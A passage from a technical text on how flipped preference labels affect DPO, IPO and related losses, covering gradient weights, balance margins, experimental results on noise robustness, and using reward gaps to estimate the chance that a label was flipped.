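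The choice between these losses may matter less than their shapes suggest. The logistic weight is about 1/2 − m/4 near m = 0, which is the slope of a squared loss with its target at 2, so the two losses differ mainly in their tails. Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with six losses, including the logistic, hinge and squared ones, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All six reached similar peak performance at a similar distance from the reference model, provided beta suited the loss. The squared loss did best with a beta near 1, and most of the others with a beta near 10. The experiments did not vary the noise rate, so they do not show how the losses compare on bad labels.

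### Opposing labels and near-identical completions

Suppose a dataset contains the same pair of completions twice, with opposite labels, and let m be the margin of the first completion over the second. Under the logistic loss, one label pushes m up with weight sigmoid(−m) and the other pushes it down with weight sigmoid(m). The pushes cancel at m = 0, but each still has a weight of one half there, so neither example is in a flat region of the loss. At m = 1, the downward push is larger by 0.46 and moves the margin back toward 0.

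The other losses respond differently to the same two labels:

- Under the squared loss, the total is 2m² plus a constant, so the margin again settles at 0.
- Under the hinge loss, the pushes are 1 and −1 everywhere between m = −1 and m = 1. They cancel across that whole range, and nothing returns the margin to 0.
- Under the sigmoid loss, the two losses add up to exactly 1 at every margin, so the two labels together have no effect at all. Losses for which this sum is constant are called symmetric, and Nishimori and colleagues build their method on that property.

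With unequal numbers of opposing labels, the logistic loss settles at a nonzero margin that depends on the noise rate.

Few datasets repeat a pair exactly, so most cancellation happens between similar pairs. In *Margin Dynamics*, Xu and colleagues write the speed at which one pair's margin changes as a sum over all pairs. Each term is a pair's gradient weight times the inner product of its margin gradient with that of the pair whose margin is changing. The pair's own term is its weight times the squared length of its margin gradient, which is never negative, but terms from other pairs can have either sign. The margin of a pair with a weight of 0.9 can therefore stand still or fall if many similar pairs with small weights push against it. A developer can't detect this from the total gradient alone, but can by recording each pair's weight, since cancelling pairs keep substantial weights and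 saturated pairs do not.

The squared length in that sum is also small when the two completions are almost the same. If they are identical, the margin's gradient is zero, so the margin stays at 0 and the loss at 0.693 however long training lasts. The weight stays at one half, so a developer who looked only at weights would think the pair was still active. HH-RLHF contains some pairs of this kind. If the completions are only similar, halving the length of the margin's gradient quarters the speed at which the pair moves its own margin.

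Text shared at the start of two completions contributes nothing to the margin or its gradient. If two 200-token completions first differ at token 190, the model computes the first 189 token probabilities from the same context in both cases, so their terms cancel exactly. The last 11 tokens can still produce a large gradient, which is what training needs if they contain the answer to a sum.

Completions of similar quality can also differ in text. The two questions about a running routine in the HH-RLHF near-tie are worded differently, so the direction does not vanish. The label, though assigned by chance, will push the model towards one wording and away from the other. A near-tie can therefore produce a full-strength update even though it contains almost nothing worth learning.

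### Whether mislabelled pairs sit in flat regions

Under the logistic loss, a pair with a flipped label moves away from the flat region during training. It would do little harm if it reached that region early. In the board-game pair from HH-RLHF, for example, the chosen reply fails to answer the question. Like every pair, this one starts at a margin of 0, and its margin falls as the model learns from other pairs that replies should answer the question. If the margin reaches −4, the pair's gradient weight is 0.982, about 55 times the 0.018 of an equally clear, correctly labeled pair at a margin of 4.

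The weight of a mislabelled pair can still become small later, if training continues long enough for the model to memorise the wrong label. Once the margin reaches 4, the weight is 0.018 and the pair is in a flat region.

The same problem affects every convex loss, meaning a loss whose slope never decreases as m grows. Tang and colleagues require the slope to be negative at m = 0, since otherwise training would not push towards the label. The slope of a convex loss is then at least as steep at any negative margin as it is at 0, so a pair that the model ranks against its label has at least the weight it started with. The hinge loss keeps this weight constant, the logistic loss increases it by up to a factor of two, and the squared loss increases it without limit. With IPO, a model that has brought clean pairs to their target of 1/2 might place a similar flipped pair at −1/2, where its weight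 is twice the initial one.

A loss that is flat at large negative margins cannot be convex. The sigmoid loss is non-convex and has a weight of 0.018 at m = −4. The Savage loss, 1 / (1 + e^m)², is also non-convex, with a weight of 0.035 at m = −4 and 0.25 at 0, although Tang and colleagues list it among their examples of a family they describe as convex. The preference methods ROPO and Hölder-DPO also rely on this kind of flatness. The drawback is that correct labels with large negative margins get just as little weight.

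Nishimori and colleagues showed experimentally that the position of the flat region matters. They trained small networks to compare images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred, and flipped some labels at random. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
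| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 68.8% |

The hinge loss is completely flat over a region of positive margins, but it did no better than the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss, which is also flat at negative margins, lost much less accuracy. These networks trained for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, which is long enough to memorise flipped labels. Language models usually make far fewer passes over their preference pairs, so the differences between losses may be smaller for them.

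Some methods that choose weights with a separate scorer must also decide how to treat pairs that the scorer ranks against their labels. Rho first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that depends on the reward model's gap. The factor is above 1 for pairs with small gaps and below 1 for pairs with large positive ones. For large negative gaps, the formula would give enormous factors. For example, if it halves large gaps, a gap of −10 would get a factor of about 148. Because such pairs may be mislabelled, Rho fixes their factor at 1. This is no worse than ordinary DPO, but the pairs keep the large weight that the logistic loss gives them.

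### When the reference model makes the loss fade too early

The loss can also saturate before the model gives the chosen completion the higher probability. The DPO margin is beta × (the trained model's log-ratio − the reference model's log-ratio), where each log-ratio is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). Suppose the reference model's log-ratio is −30 and the trained model's is −5. With beta = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 30) = 2.5 and the gradient weight is 0.076. The pair now has little effect on training, even though the model still gives the rejected completion about 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

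Chen and colleagues prove that when the reference model's log-ratio for a pair is −c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most −log sigmoid(beta × c). The following values are for beta = 0.1.

| Reference log-ratio | Margin needed | Loss needed | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| −60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

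Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, so the average loss can fall a long way while few rankings change. Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on HH-RLHF. They followed 1,000 training pairs and checked which completion in each pair had the higher probability under the model. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well after the model had begun to overfit.

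Ranking accuracy is also low in models that have finished preference training. Chen and colleagues tested several open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, and found accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets. On one dataset with several annotators per pair, Zephyr scored 42%, whereas a model that minimised the DPO loss perfectly would typically score 99%. The 99% figure is somewhat inflated because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a small panel as near-certainty.

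A model with low ranking accuracy can also still produce good output. Chosen completions tend to be longer, and longer completions usually have a lower total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the completion's length, Zephyr's ranking accuracy rose from 42% to 54%. They also compared ranking accuracy with how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers. Both rose while the model was close to the reference, but later in training ranking accuracy kept rising while GPT-4 preferred the model's answers less often.

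In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected completion the higher probability, and call the early fading of the gradient on such pairs "premature satisfaction". Even when the reference model had already been through preference training, about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback were pessimistic, so a better reference model reduces the problem but leaves much of it in place.

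Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example above, the margin becomes 0.1 × (−5 − 0) = −0.5 and the weight rises from 0.076 to 0.622. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B with otherwise identical settings, the model gave the chosen completion the higher probability in 60.4% of evaluation pairs with HyPO, up from 55.9% with DPO. An AI judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time.

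Yuan and colleagues also report a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on benchmark win rates, but that version of HyPO adds a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin. In their Llama 3 tests, removing both additions shrank the average advantage over DPO from 8.9 percentage points to 4.7, so the change to the loss accounts for roughly half of the gain in those tests.

Whether the gradient fades too early depends on what DPO is supposed to achieve. If 80% of annotators prefer the chosen completion, the ideal margin under the Bradley-Terry model is log 4, or 1.39. With a reference log-ratio of −30, the trained model's log-ratio should then end up at about −16, which still favours the rejected completion. A model that has reached −5 has already gone past the DPO optimum. It has stopped too early only if the goal is to make the chosen completion more probable than the rejected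 one.

That standard works poorly when the label is wrong. Suppose the label in the example is flipped, and the reference model correctly gave the "rejected" completion a far higher probability. DPO's early fading then helps somewhat, because the push weakens while the model being trained still gives the better answer a higher probability. HyPO would keep pushing with a weight of 0.622. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes mostly reliable labels and may amplify noise when many are wrong. The reference model's log-ratio is not enough to determine whether a label is wrong, since a value of −30 could come from a good answer that the reference model rarely writes or from a bad answer that an annotator marked as chosen by mistake.

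## What flipped labels do over the course of training

When a dataset contains flipped labels, most pairs push the model towards the better completion and the flipped ones push it away. *Margin Dynamics* (Xu et al.) calculates where these pushes balance under DPO and IPO, assuming that all pairs share one margin. This is a strong simplification, but it gives definite numbers to compare with real training runs.

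### Where the opposing pushes balance

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs so alike that every update moves their margins together, and a share epsilon of them have flipped labels. Let m be the margin measured against the correct label, so that a correctly labelled pair has a margin of m and a flipped pair has a margin of −m. The weights are the same as for two opposing labels on one pair, sigmoid(−m) upward and sigmoid(m) downward. Because they add up to 1, the average push is

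(1 − epsilon) × sigmoid(−m) − epsilon × sigmoid(m) = sigmoid(−m) − epsilon.

It is zero when sigmoid(−m) equals epsilon. Solving 1 / (1 + e^m) = epsilon for m gives

m* = log((1 − epsilon) / epsilon).

At 10% noise, m* is log 9, or about 2.2. It is 2.9 at 5% noise, 1.4 at 20% and 0 at 50%. The average push is positive below m* and negative above it, so m* is a stable stationary point.

When 10% of labels are flipped, each correct pair still has a weight of 0.1 at the balance point and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.9, so nine correct pairs raise the margin as much as one flipped pair lowers it. This balance holds only on average. With four pairs per update, about two thirds of updates contain no flipped pair and raise the margin, and the others usually lower it.

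The formula assumes that every annotator would choose the same completion if no labels were flipped. If only 80% would, the balance at 20% noise is 0.75, as calculated earlier, rather than 1.39.

### Growth without noise, and the effect on IPO

Without flips, the push is sigmoid(−m), which is always positive. If time is measured in units that absorb beta and the learning rate, the margin follows

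dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 gives m + e^m = t + 1. Once m is large, e^m dominates the left side and m is close to log t. The margin reaches 2 after 8.4 units of time, 4 after 58 and 6 after 408.

With 10% noise, the right side of the equation becomes 1 / (1 + e^m) − 0.1. The margin then takes 3.8 units of time to reach 1, compared with 2.7 without noise, and 20 to reach 2, compared with 8.4. The margin never exceeds 2.2. Flips therefore slow early training only modestly, and a short run may end before the limit matters.

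For IPO, a correct pair contributes (m − 1/2)² and a flipped pair (m + 1/2)². The average push is

(1 − 2 × epsilon) − 2m,

which is zero at m = (1 − 2 × epsilon) / 2. Noise shrinks the target from 0.5 to 0.4 at 10% and to 0.3 at 20%. The speed of approach depends on the −2m term, which noise leaves unchanged.

Label noise gives DPO's margin a finite limit, where before it had none. Xu and colleagues call this change a "phase transition" and argue that IPO is robust to noise because it doesn't go through one. The derivation supports the weaker claim that noise changes IPO's margin less than DPO's, because IPO already limits the margin without noise. Below 50% noise, both losses settle at a margin with the correct sign, and at both balance points a flipped pair has (1 − epsilon) / epsilon times the weight of a correct one.

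### Tests on language models

To test the formula, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Each problem had one completion verified as correct and one incorrect completion. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, and set beta to 0.1. Their margins exclude beta, so the prediction in their units is m* / 0.1.

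| Labels flipped | Predicted DPO margin | Measured DPO margin | Measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 1,041 | – |
| 5% | 29 | 114 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 14 | 64 | 4.6 |

The measured margin falls as noise rises, as predicted, but it is about four times the predicted size. To correct for this, a fitted constant, beta_eff, replaces beta in the formula. It is estimated as beta / 4.4 from the run without noise and kept fixed for the noisy runs. The adjusted predictions are 130 at 5% noise, 97 at 10% and 61 at 20%. The first is about 14% too high, and the other two are close to the measurements.

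The fit leaves much unexplained. Xu and colleagues define beta_eff as the speed at which a margin moves, relative to its gradient weight. A change in speed would scale the upward and downward pushes equally and so would not change the balance between them. Putting beta_eff into the formula for the balance is therefore an extra assumption. The researchers attribute the shift to interference between pairs, which could change the balance, but they can't yet predict its size. The fitted constant is beta / 4.4 with 500 problems and about beta / 1.9 on larger datasets. In a related test of label smoothing, the margins were 25 to 35 times the prediction.

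Without noise, the DPO margin after 1,000 steps also varied a lot across four random seeds: 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. The lowest is not far above the 114 measured at 5% noise, and the researchers give only one figure for each noise rate. Results on other data make the direction of the effect more convincing. Adding 10% noise reduced the final margin from 465 to 44 on a larger set of MATH problems, from 257 to 41 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 160 to 46 on MBPP (short programs).

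The evidence on IPO is less precise. On those three datasets, IPO's predicted margin was 5 without noise and 4 with 10% noise. The measured margins ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 without noise and from 0.3 to 7.1 with noise. These results confirm that IPO keeps margins small, but they are too scattered to test the factor 1 − 2 × epsilon.

### When the model can learn each label separately

The measured DPO margin, including beta, is 9.7 at 10% noise. If every pair had that margin, correct pairs would have almost no weight, flipped pairs would have nearly full weight, and the margin would be falling. Something must have weakened the flipped pairs' downward push on the margin.

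One candidate is memorisation. A model can change one pair's margin without changing the others as much. It could learn to favour the evasive reply in the board-game pair while still ranking evasive replies below useful ones elsewhere. Once the model has learned a flipped label this way, that pair's weight falls and the pair no longer holds back the shared margin. In the extreme case, where every pair has its own parameters, each margin grows in the direction of its recorded label and there is no balance.

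The logistic loss speeds this up. At the balance point for 10% noise, a flipped pair has nine times the weight of a correct one, so any part of its margin that can move independently moves nine times as fast. If each MATH problem supplied one pair, 1,000 steps with four pairs each would be eight passes over the data, which may be enough for substantial memorisation. Xu and colleagues do not report separate margins for the flipped pairs, which would show whether this happened.

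Other studies suggest that models learn the common pattern first and individual flips later. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked the loss of each pair over several passes of reward-model training. Most pairs soon had a low loss. Others kept a high loss, or had a fluctuating loss with predictions that stayed close to chance. The pairs were grouped by their losses, so the groups don't prove that the slow pairs were mislabelled. But when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, 78% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% were flipped.

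Early in training, even this separation is weak. The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses margins to estimate which labels are flipped and corrects the loss accordingly. With 20% of labels flipped, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared one training pass with two on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a method that flags pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Depending on the noise rate, 17% to 42% of flagged pairs were truly flipped after one pass, and 24% to 50% after two. If the model had already memorised most flips by the second pass, we would expect this share to fall.

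The number of safe passes over the data seems to depend on the setup. *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model for businesses, reports that its reward models memorised heavily and that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality pairs before a second stage on 350,000 better ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), by contrast, reward models that made five passes over HelpSteer2 declined only moderately when half of the labels were random. Their average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. A random label is still right about half the time, so only about 25% of the labels were flipped.

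Models do not necessarily memorise the hardest pairs either. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets. For each pair, they compared the probability that models trained on it assigned to the recorded preference with the probability that the other models assigned. Training on a pair raised this probability most where people had a strong preference, although models often predicted such pairs well without training on them. This may be partly because the loss for one dataset used the strength of the preference, but the pattern also appeared on the other dataset. The researchers did not deliberately flip any labels, so the experiment does not show whether a flipped label is easier to memorise on an obvious pair than on a near-tie.

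### Generalization when training stops early

Im and Li analyse training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value, which avoids the question of memorisation. Since all pairs start with the same weight, the first updates roughly average the directions of all the labels. Each flipped label cancels a correct one, so the average keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor 1 − 2 × epsilon.

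That average shrinks, but its random variation does not. To keep the same ratio of signal to variation, a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2 × epsilon)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. This factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Im and Li find the same dependence on epsilon for data that is hard to separate.

Their theorem applies to a simplified task in which the model chooses between two tokens. The model represents each prompt as a vector, and the vectors form two clusters with opposite correct answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the error rate on new prompts is at most

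c × exp(−d × gamma² / (5 × (2 + gamma))),

where c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions and gamma measures how tight the clusters are. The bound does not contain epsilon. It holds for any noise rate below one half minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly as sqrt(log N / N) for N samples. Close to 50% noise the guarantee fails, and the expected error rises to one half along a nearly straight line.

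To test this, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about AI behaviour, with up to half of the labels flipped. They chose two behaviours that the model separates to different degrees, with a distance between the average vectors of the two classes of 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy withstood more noise on the first behaviour under DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, so the pattern held for IPO despite its finite target. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours better and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and was less robust.

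These questions follow one simple rule, so thousands of correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones. Preferences between long, open-ended replies follow no comparably simple rule, so a developer can't assume the same tolerance for flipped labels.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on whether the flips are random. Im and Li expect their result to hold when flip probabilities differ between samples, with the average replacing epsilon. That seems safe only if the flip probability is unrelated to the pair's content. Luo and colleagues simulated random and content-dependent flips with a linear model, flipping between 10% and 40% of labels. The angle between the direction that DPO learned and the true one averaged 0.38 radians when flips were random and 0.59 when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 0.15 in both cases.

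### How much quality falls

The most systematic early measurements come from Gao and colleagues. They sampled eight completions per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, formed four pairs, and labelled them with the three simulated annotators described earlier. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined the correct labels. After DPO training, they measured how often this reward model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's.

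Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The often-quoted finding that 10 points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points therefore applies to datasets whose labels are already close to random. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it slightly worse at 50%. Im and Li predict this pattern of a slow decline followed by a steep one for data that the model separates fairly well.

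Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. A stronger KL penalty did not help, and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made results worse. Keeping only pairs on which the large reward model was confident that one completion was better helped when the noise came from the reward gap or from errors in the scores, because both concentrate mistakes on near-ties. A confidence threshold of 80% improved results in these two cases even though it removed more than half of the data, but a threshold of 99% removed too much. Filtering did not help with the third noise type, uniform flips, because it used only the size of the reward gap and did not check whether the label matched the reward model's ranking. That check would have exposed every flip in this experiment, but only because the reward model was correct by definition.

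More recent studies find large differences between datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters and measured how often the models ranked pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
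| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

On RewardBench, the model trained on HH-RLHF lost only 2 points at 40% noise, while the model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected dataset, lost 23. Part of the reason may be that the HH-RLHF model scored lower even without noise. Developers who have paid for clean data therefore can't rely on robustness results from HH-RLHF.

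The measured damage also depends on what the model is compared with. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO models' answers with reference answers, 20% noise lowered the win rate from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness. Luo and colleagues compared each DPO model trained on noisy labels directly with one trained on the original labels for the same UltraFeedback pairs. The noisy-label model's win rate was 45.9% at 10% noise, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%, where 50% would mean no damage. The direct comparison is more sensitive because two models can differ noticeably even when the answers of both are usually preferred to weaker ones.

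Ranking accuracy can also miss damage from flipped labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that moderate flipping barely changed the accuracy of reward models but made them less confident. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both effects on HH-RLHF. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving at about 16% noise in a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% in one with 2 billion. If the gap scaled with 1 − 2 × epsilon, it would halve at 25% noise.

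Wu found that label noise made reward models worse at choosing answers, rather than only rescaling their scores. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. As the noise rate rose, the chosen answers got worse according to a reward model trained on the original labels, and at 50% noise they were no better than random picks. Yet the noisy reward models gave their choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

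*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance at 50% noise, while its own method, which trains a model to write out judgments before scoring, performed much better. Labels this noisy contain no information, so the method's remaining ability must come from earlier training. With 10% to 20% noise, the method's best result was higher than without noise. *PaTaRM* attributes this to noise disrupting superficial shortcuts, but the gain is in peak performance, which a lucky choice of checkpoint can also raise.

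Studies differ on how much it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues found that their three noise types did similar harm at the same noise rate, even though two of them concentrated errors on near-ties. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, however, the new model learned almost no average reward gap, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left the average mostly intact. Random noise flips the label of a near-tie at most half the time, whereas Wu flipped every selected label, which made weak evidence consistently wrong. This difference does not explain why flipping the pairs with the largest gaps did so little damage, since the logistic loss gives a flipped label the most weight when the model strongly contradicts it.

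## What the reward gap reveals about a label

A developer who suspects that some labels are flipped rarely knows which ones. A natural way to find them is to score both completions in each pair and look for pairs where the label marks the lower-scoring completion as preferred. How strongly such a mismatch suggests a flipped label depends on the gap between the two scores and on where the scores come from.

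### Three gaps and when they carry information

A separate reward model can score the whole dataset before the language model's preference training starts. This requires another training run, or ten for an ensemble of ten reward models. The developer must also choose which labels to train the reward model on. A model trained on the suspect labels may memorise some of the errors, while one trained on labels from other annotators may contradict a label only because the two groups wanted different things.

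DPO's loss already contains the reward gap, or margin, of every pair in the current batch. Computing the margin of any other pair takes extra computation because, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) notes, the pair has to pass through both the model in training and the reference model. Luo and colleagues rescale the margin m to tanh(m / 2), which lies between −1 and 1 and equals twice the model's probability for the recorded label, minus 1. A margin of 0 stays at 0, while a margin of −4 becomes −0.96, which means the model strongly favors the response labeled as rejected.

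The third gap uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The logarithm of a text's perplexity is its average negative log-probability per token. The perplexity difference of a pair is

log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected).

The log-perplexity difference has the opposite sign to a reward gap, so a large positive value suggests a flipped label. Computing it requires only one language model, without a reference model or reward model. However, it depends on completion length because the average includes the prompt. Suppose a 100-token prompt has an average log-probability of −3 per token, and two completions of 20 and 100 tokens both average −1. The log-perplexities are 320 / 120 = 2.67 and 400 / 200 = 2.00. The longer completion's log-perplexity is 0.67 lower, even though both completions are equally predictable per token on average.

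| Gap | What it requires | When it carries information |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | One or more trained reward models | Before the language model's preference training |
| DPO margin | The model in training and its reference model | After the model learns the common pattern, before it memorises flips |
| Perplexity difference | One language model | After that model has learned the relevant preferences |

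A perplexity difference and a DPO margin can also rank the two completions in opposite orders. In the earlier example with a reference log-ratio of −30, the DPO margin was 2.5 although the model still assigned a higher probability to the rejected completion. A test based on raw probabilities may flag such a pair when one based on the DPO margin does not. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) expresses the same mismatch as a negative threshold in the hinge loss that DPO approaches for large beta.

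The DPO margin is useful for only part of a run. It is zero for every pair at the first step, and once the model has memorised a flipped label, that pair may have a margin of 4 and look more trustworthy than a correctly labelled near-tie. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) describes the same problem in text classification with 40% label noise. Wrongly labelled examples had higher losses than correct ones, but the two distributions grew more alike during training, so a fixed loss threshold became less reliable. Liang and colleagues also saw the gap between correct and wrong labels narrow between the first and second passes of DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, however, flagged pairs were more often truly flipped after two passes than after one. Developers therefore have to find out when the margin is useful in their own setup, for example by deliberately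 flipping a few hundred labels and tracking their margins.

### From a gap to the chance of a flip

Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and each label then flips with probability epsilon. Let g be the true reward of the completion recorded as chosen minus that of the other. The record is then either a surviving choice, with probability (1 − epsilon) × sigmoid(g), or a flipped one, with probability epsilon × sigmoid(−g). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flip is

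P(flip) = epsilon × sigmoid(−g) / [(1 − epsilon) × sigmoid(g) + epsilon × sigmoid(−g)].

Since sigmoid(−g) / sigmoid(g) = e^(−g), this is simpler as odds:

odds of a flip = [epsilon / (1 − epsilon)] × e^(−g).

The noise rate sets the starting odds, and each unit of negative gap multiplies them by about 2.7.

| True gap g | 5% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 3% | 8% |
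| 0 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| −2 | 28% | 65% | 83% |
| −4 | 74% | 93% | 97% |

A label is more likely to be flipped than correct only when g falls below −log((1 − epsilon) / epsilon), which is −1.4 at 20% noise and −2.9 at 5%. The cleaner the dataset, the more negative the gap must be. This threshold is the negative of the margin at which flipped and correct labels balance under DPO.

At g = 0, the chance that the label is flipped equals the noise rate, so the gap adds no information about whether it was flipped. A zero gap does suggest that the two completions are nearly tied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when the two completions are too similar. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also treats a small gap as a sign that the label is uncertain.

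In the formula, a "flip" means that the recorded label reverses the annotator's choice. At g = −2, the completion recorded as preferred is the worse one whether or not the label was flipped, but 12% of annotators would have chosen it. So at 20% noise, the formula gives a 35% chance that the annotator's choice was recorded correctly.

The share of flips a threshold catches depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are exact ties and half have a true difference of 3, with 20% noise in both groups. Flagging every pair with g = −3 catches 95% of the flips among the clear pairs, and 83% of the flagged pairs are flips. It catches none of the flips among the ties, so it finds slightly under half of all flips. The missed flips among the ties matter less because an exact tie has no correct label.

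These figures assume that the developer knows g. In practice a scorer estimates it, and the estimate may be on the wrong scale. If a reward model's scores are twice as large as they should be, a reported gap of −4 is really −2, and the chance of a flip at 20% noise is 65% instead of 93%. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward models as proxies, not absolute measuring devices, and recommends checking their calibration as well as their accuracy on held-out pairs.

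A scorer trained on the noisy labels has the opposite problem, because flips shrink its gaps. If it fits the label probabilities exactly at 20% noise, its gap stays between −1.39 and 1.39, the same limit that Xu and colleagues derive for DPO's shared margin. A true gap of −2 becomes −0.99, and a true gap of −4 becomes −1.32. Using these shrunken gaps in the formula gives flip chances of 40% and 48% instead of the correct 65% and 93%. The developer can undo the shrinkage by taking the sigmoid of the scorer's gap, subtracting epsilon and dividing by 1 − 2 × epsilon, which recovers sigmoid(g). But the scorer's gaps for the 65% and 93% cases differ by only a third of a unit, so small errors in the scorer can still change the estimated flip chance substantially.

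### How close to its optimum a DPO model must be

Liang and colleagues derive a condition for separating clean and flipped pairs by their DPO loss. Take one pair with a correct label and one with a flipped label, and let P1 and P2 be the true probabilities that annotators prefer the better completion in each. Since uniform flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the factor 1 − 2 × epsilon, a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly gives the clean pair's recorded label a higher probability than the flipped pair's, by (1 − 2 × epsilon) × (P1 + P2 − 1). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, so at this optimum the clean pair has the lower loss. Now suppose that the model has not converged and that each probability may be off by up to delta. In the worst case, the clean pair's probability is too low by delta and the flipped pair's is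 too high by delta, which reduces the difference by 2 × delta. The losses are certain to be in the right order only if

delta < (1 − 2 × epsilon) / 2 × (P1 + P2 − 1).

This is Theorem 3.3 of *ROPO*. With 30% noise and a true preference of 60% on both pairs, the perfect model gives the two recorded labels probabilities of 54% and 46%. These are 8 points apart, so the unconverged model must be within 4 points of the perfect model on each pair. The table below gives the permitted error in percentage points when both pairs have the same true preference.

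| Noise rate | 60% preference | 80% preference | 95% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| 30% | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO has trouble telling noisy pairs from clean ones. That is fair for weak preferences, but the table shows a good deal of room for error when annotators nearly all agree. The condition also covers the worst case, so a model with larger errors may still put most pairs in the right order. However, the theorem assumes an optimum that fits label probabilities. A model trained to convergence on a finite dataset with one label per pair can memorise every label instead, and its reward gaps would then no longer separate noisy pairs from clean ones. The derivation uses only the logistic loss and the Bradley-Terry model, so the same limit applies to a reward model trained on noisy labels.

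In Liang and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries, about 34% of the labels were noisy in the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss. If the run used the lower of the two noise rates they tested, 20% added flips, a random selection of pairs would have contained about 20%. With their proposed loss, which gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, the share was 60%. The 34% and 60% figures probably understate how many of the selected labels were wrong, because the researchers counted only the flips they had added, and the original labels contain errors too.

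### Ten reward models vote on HH-RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF, Part II*, which Wang and colleagues published in early 2024, was an influential attempt to sort a real preference dataset by reward gap. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, changing only the order of the data, and computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's ten reward gaps. Each model started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and made one pass over the data.

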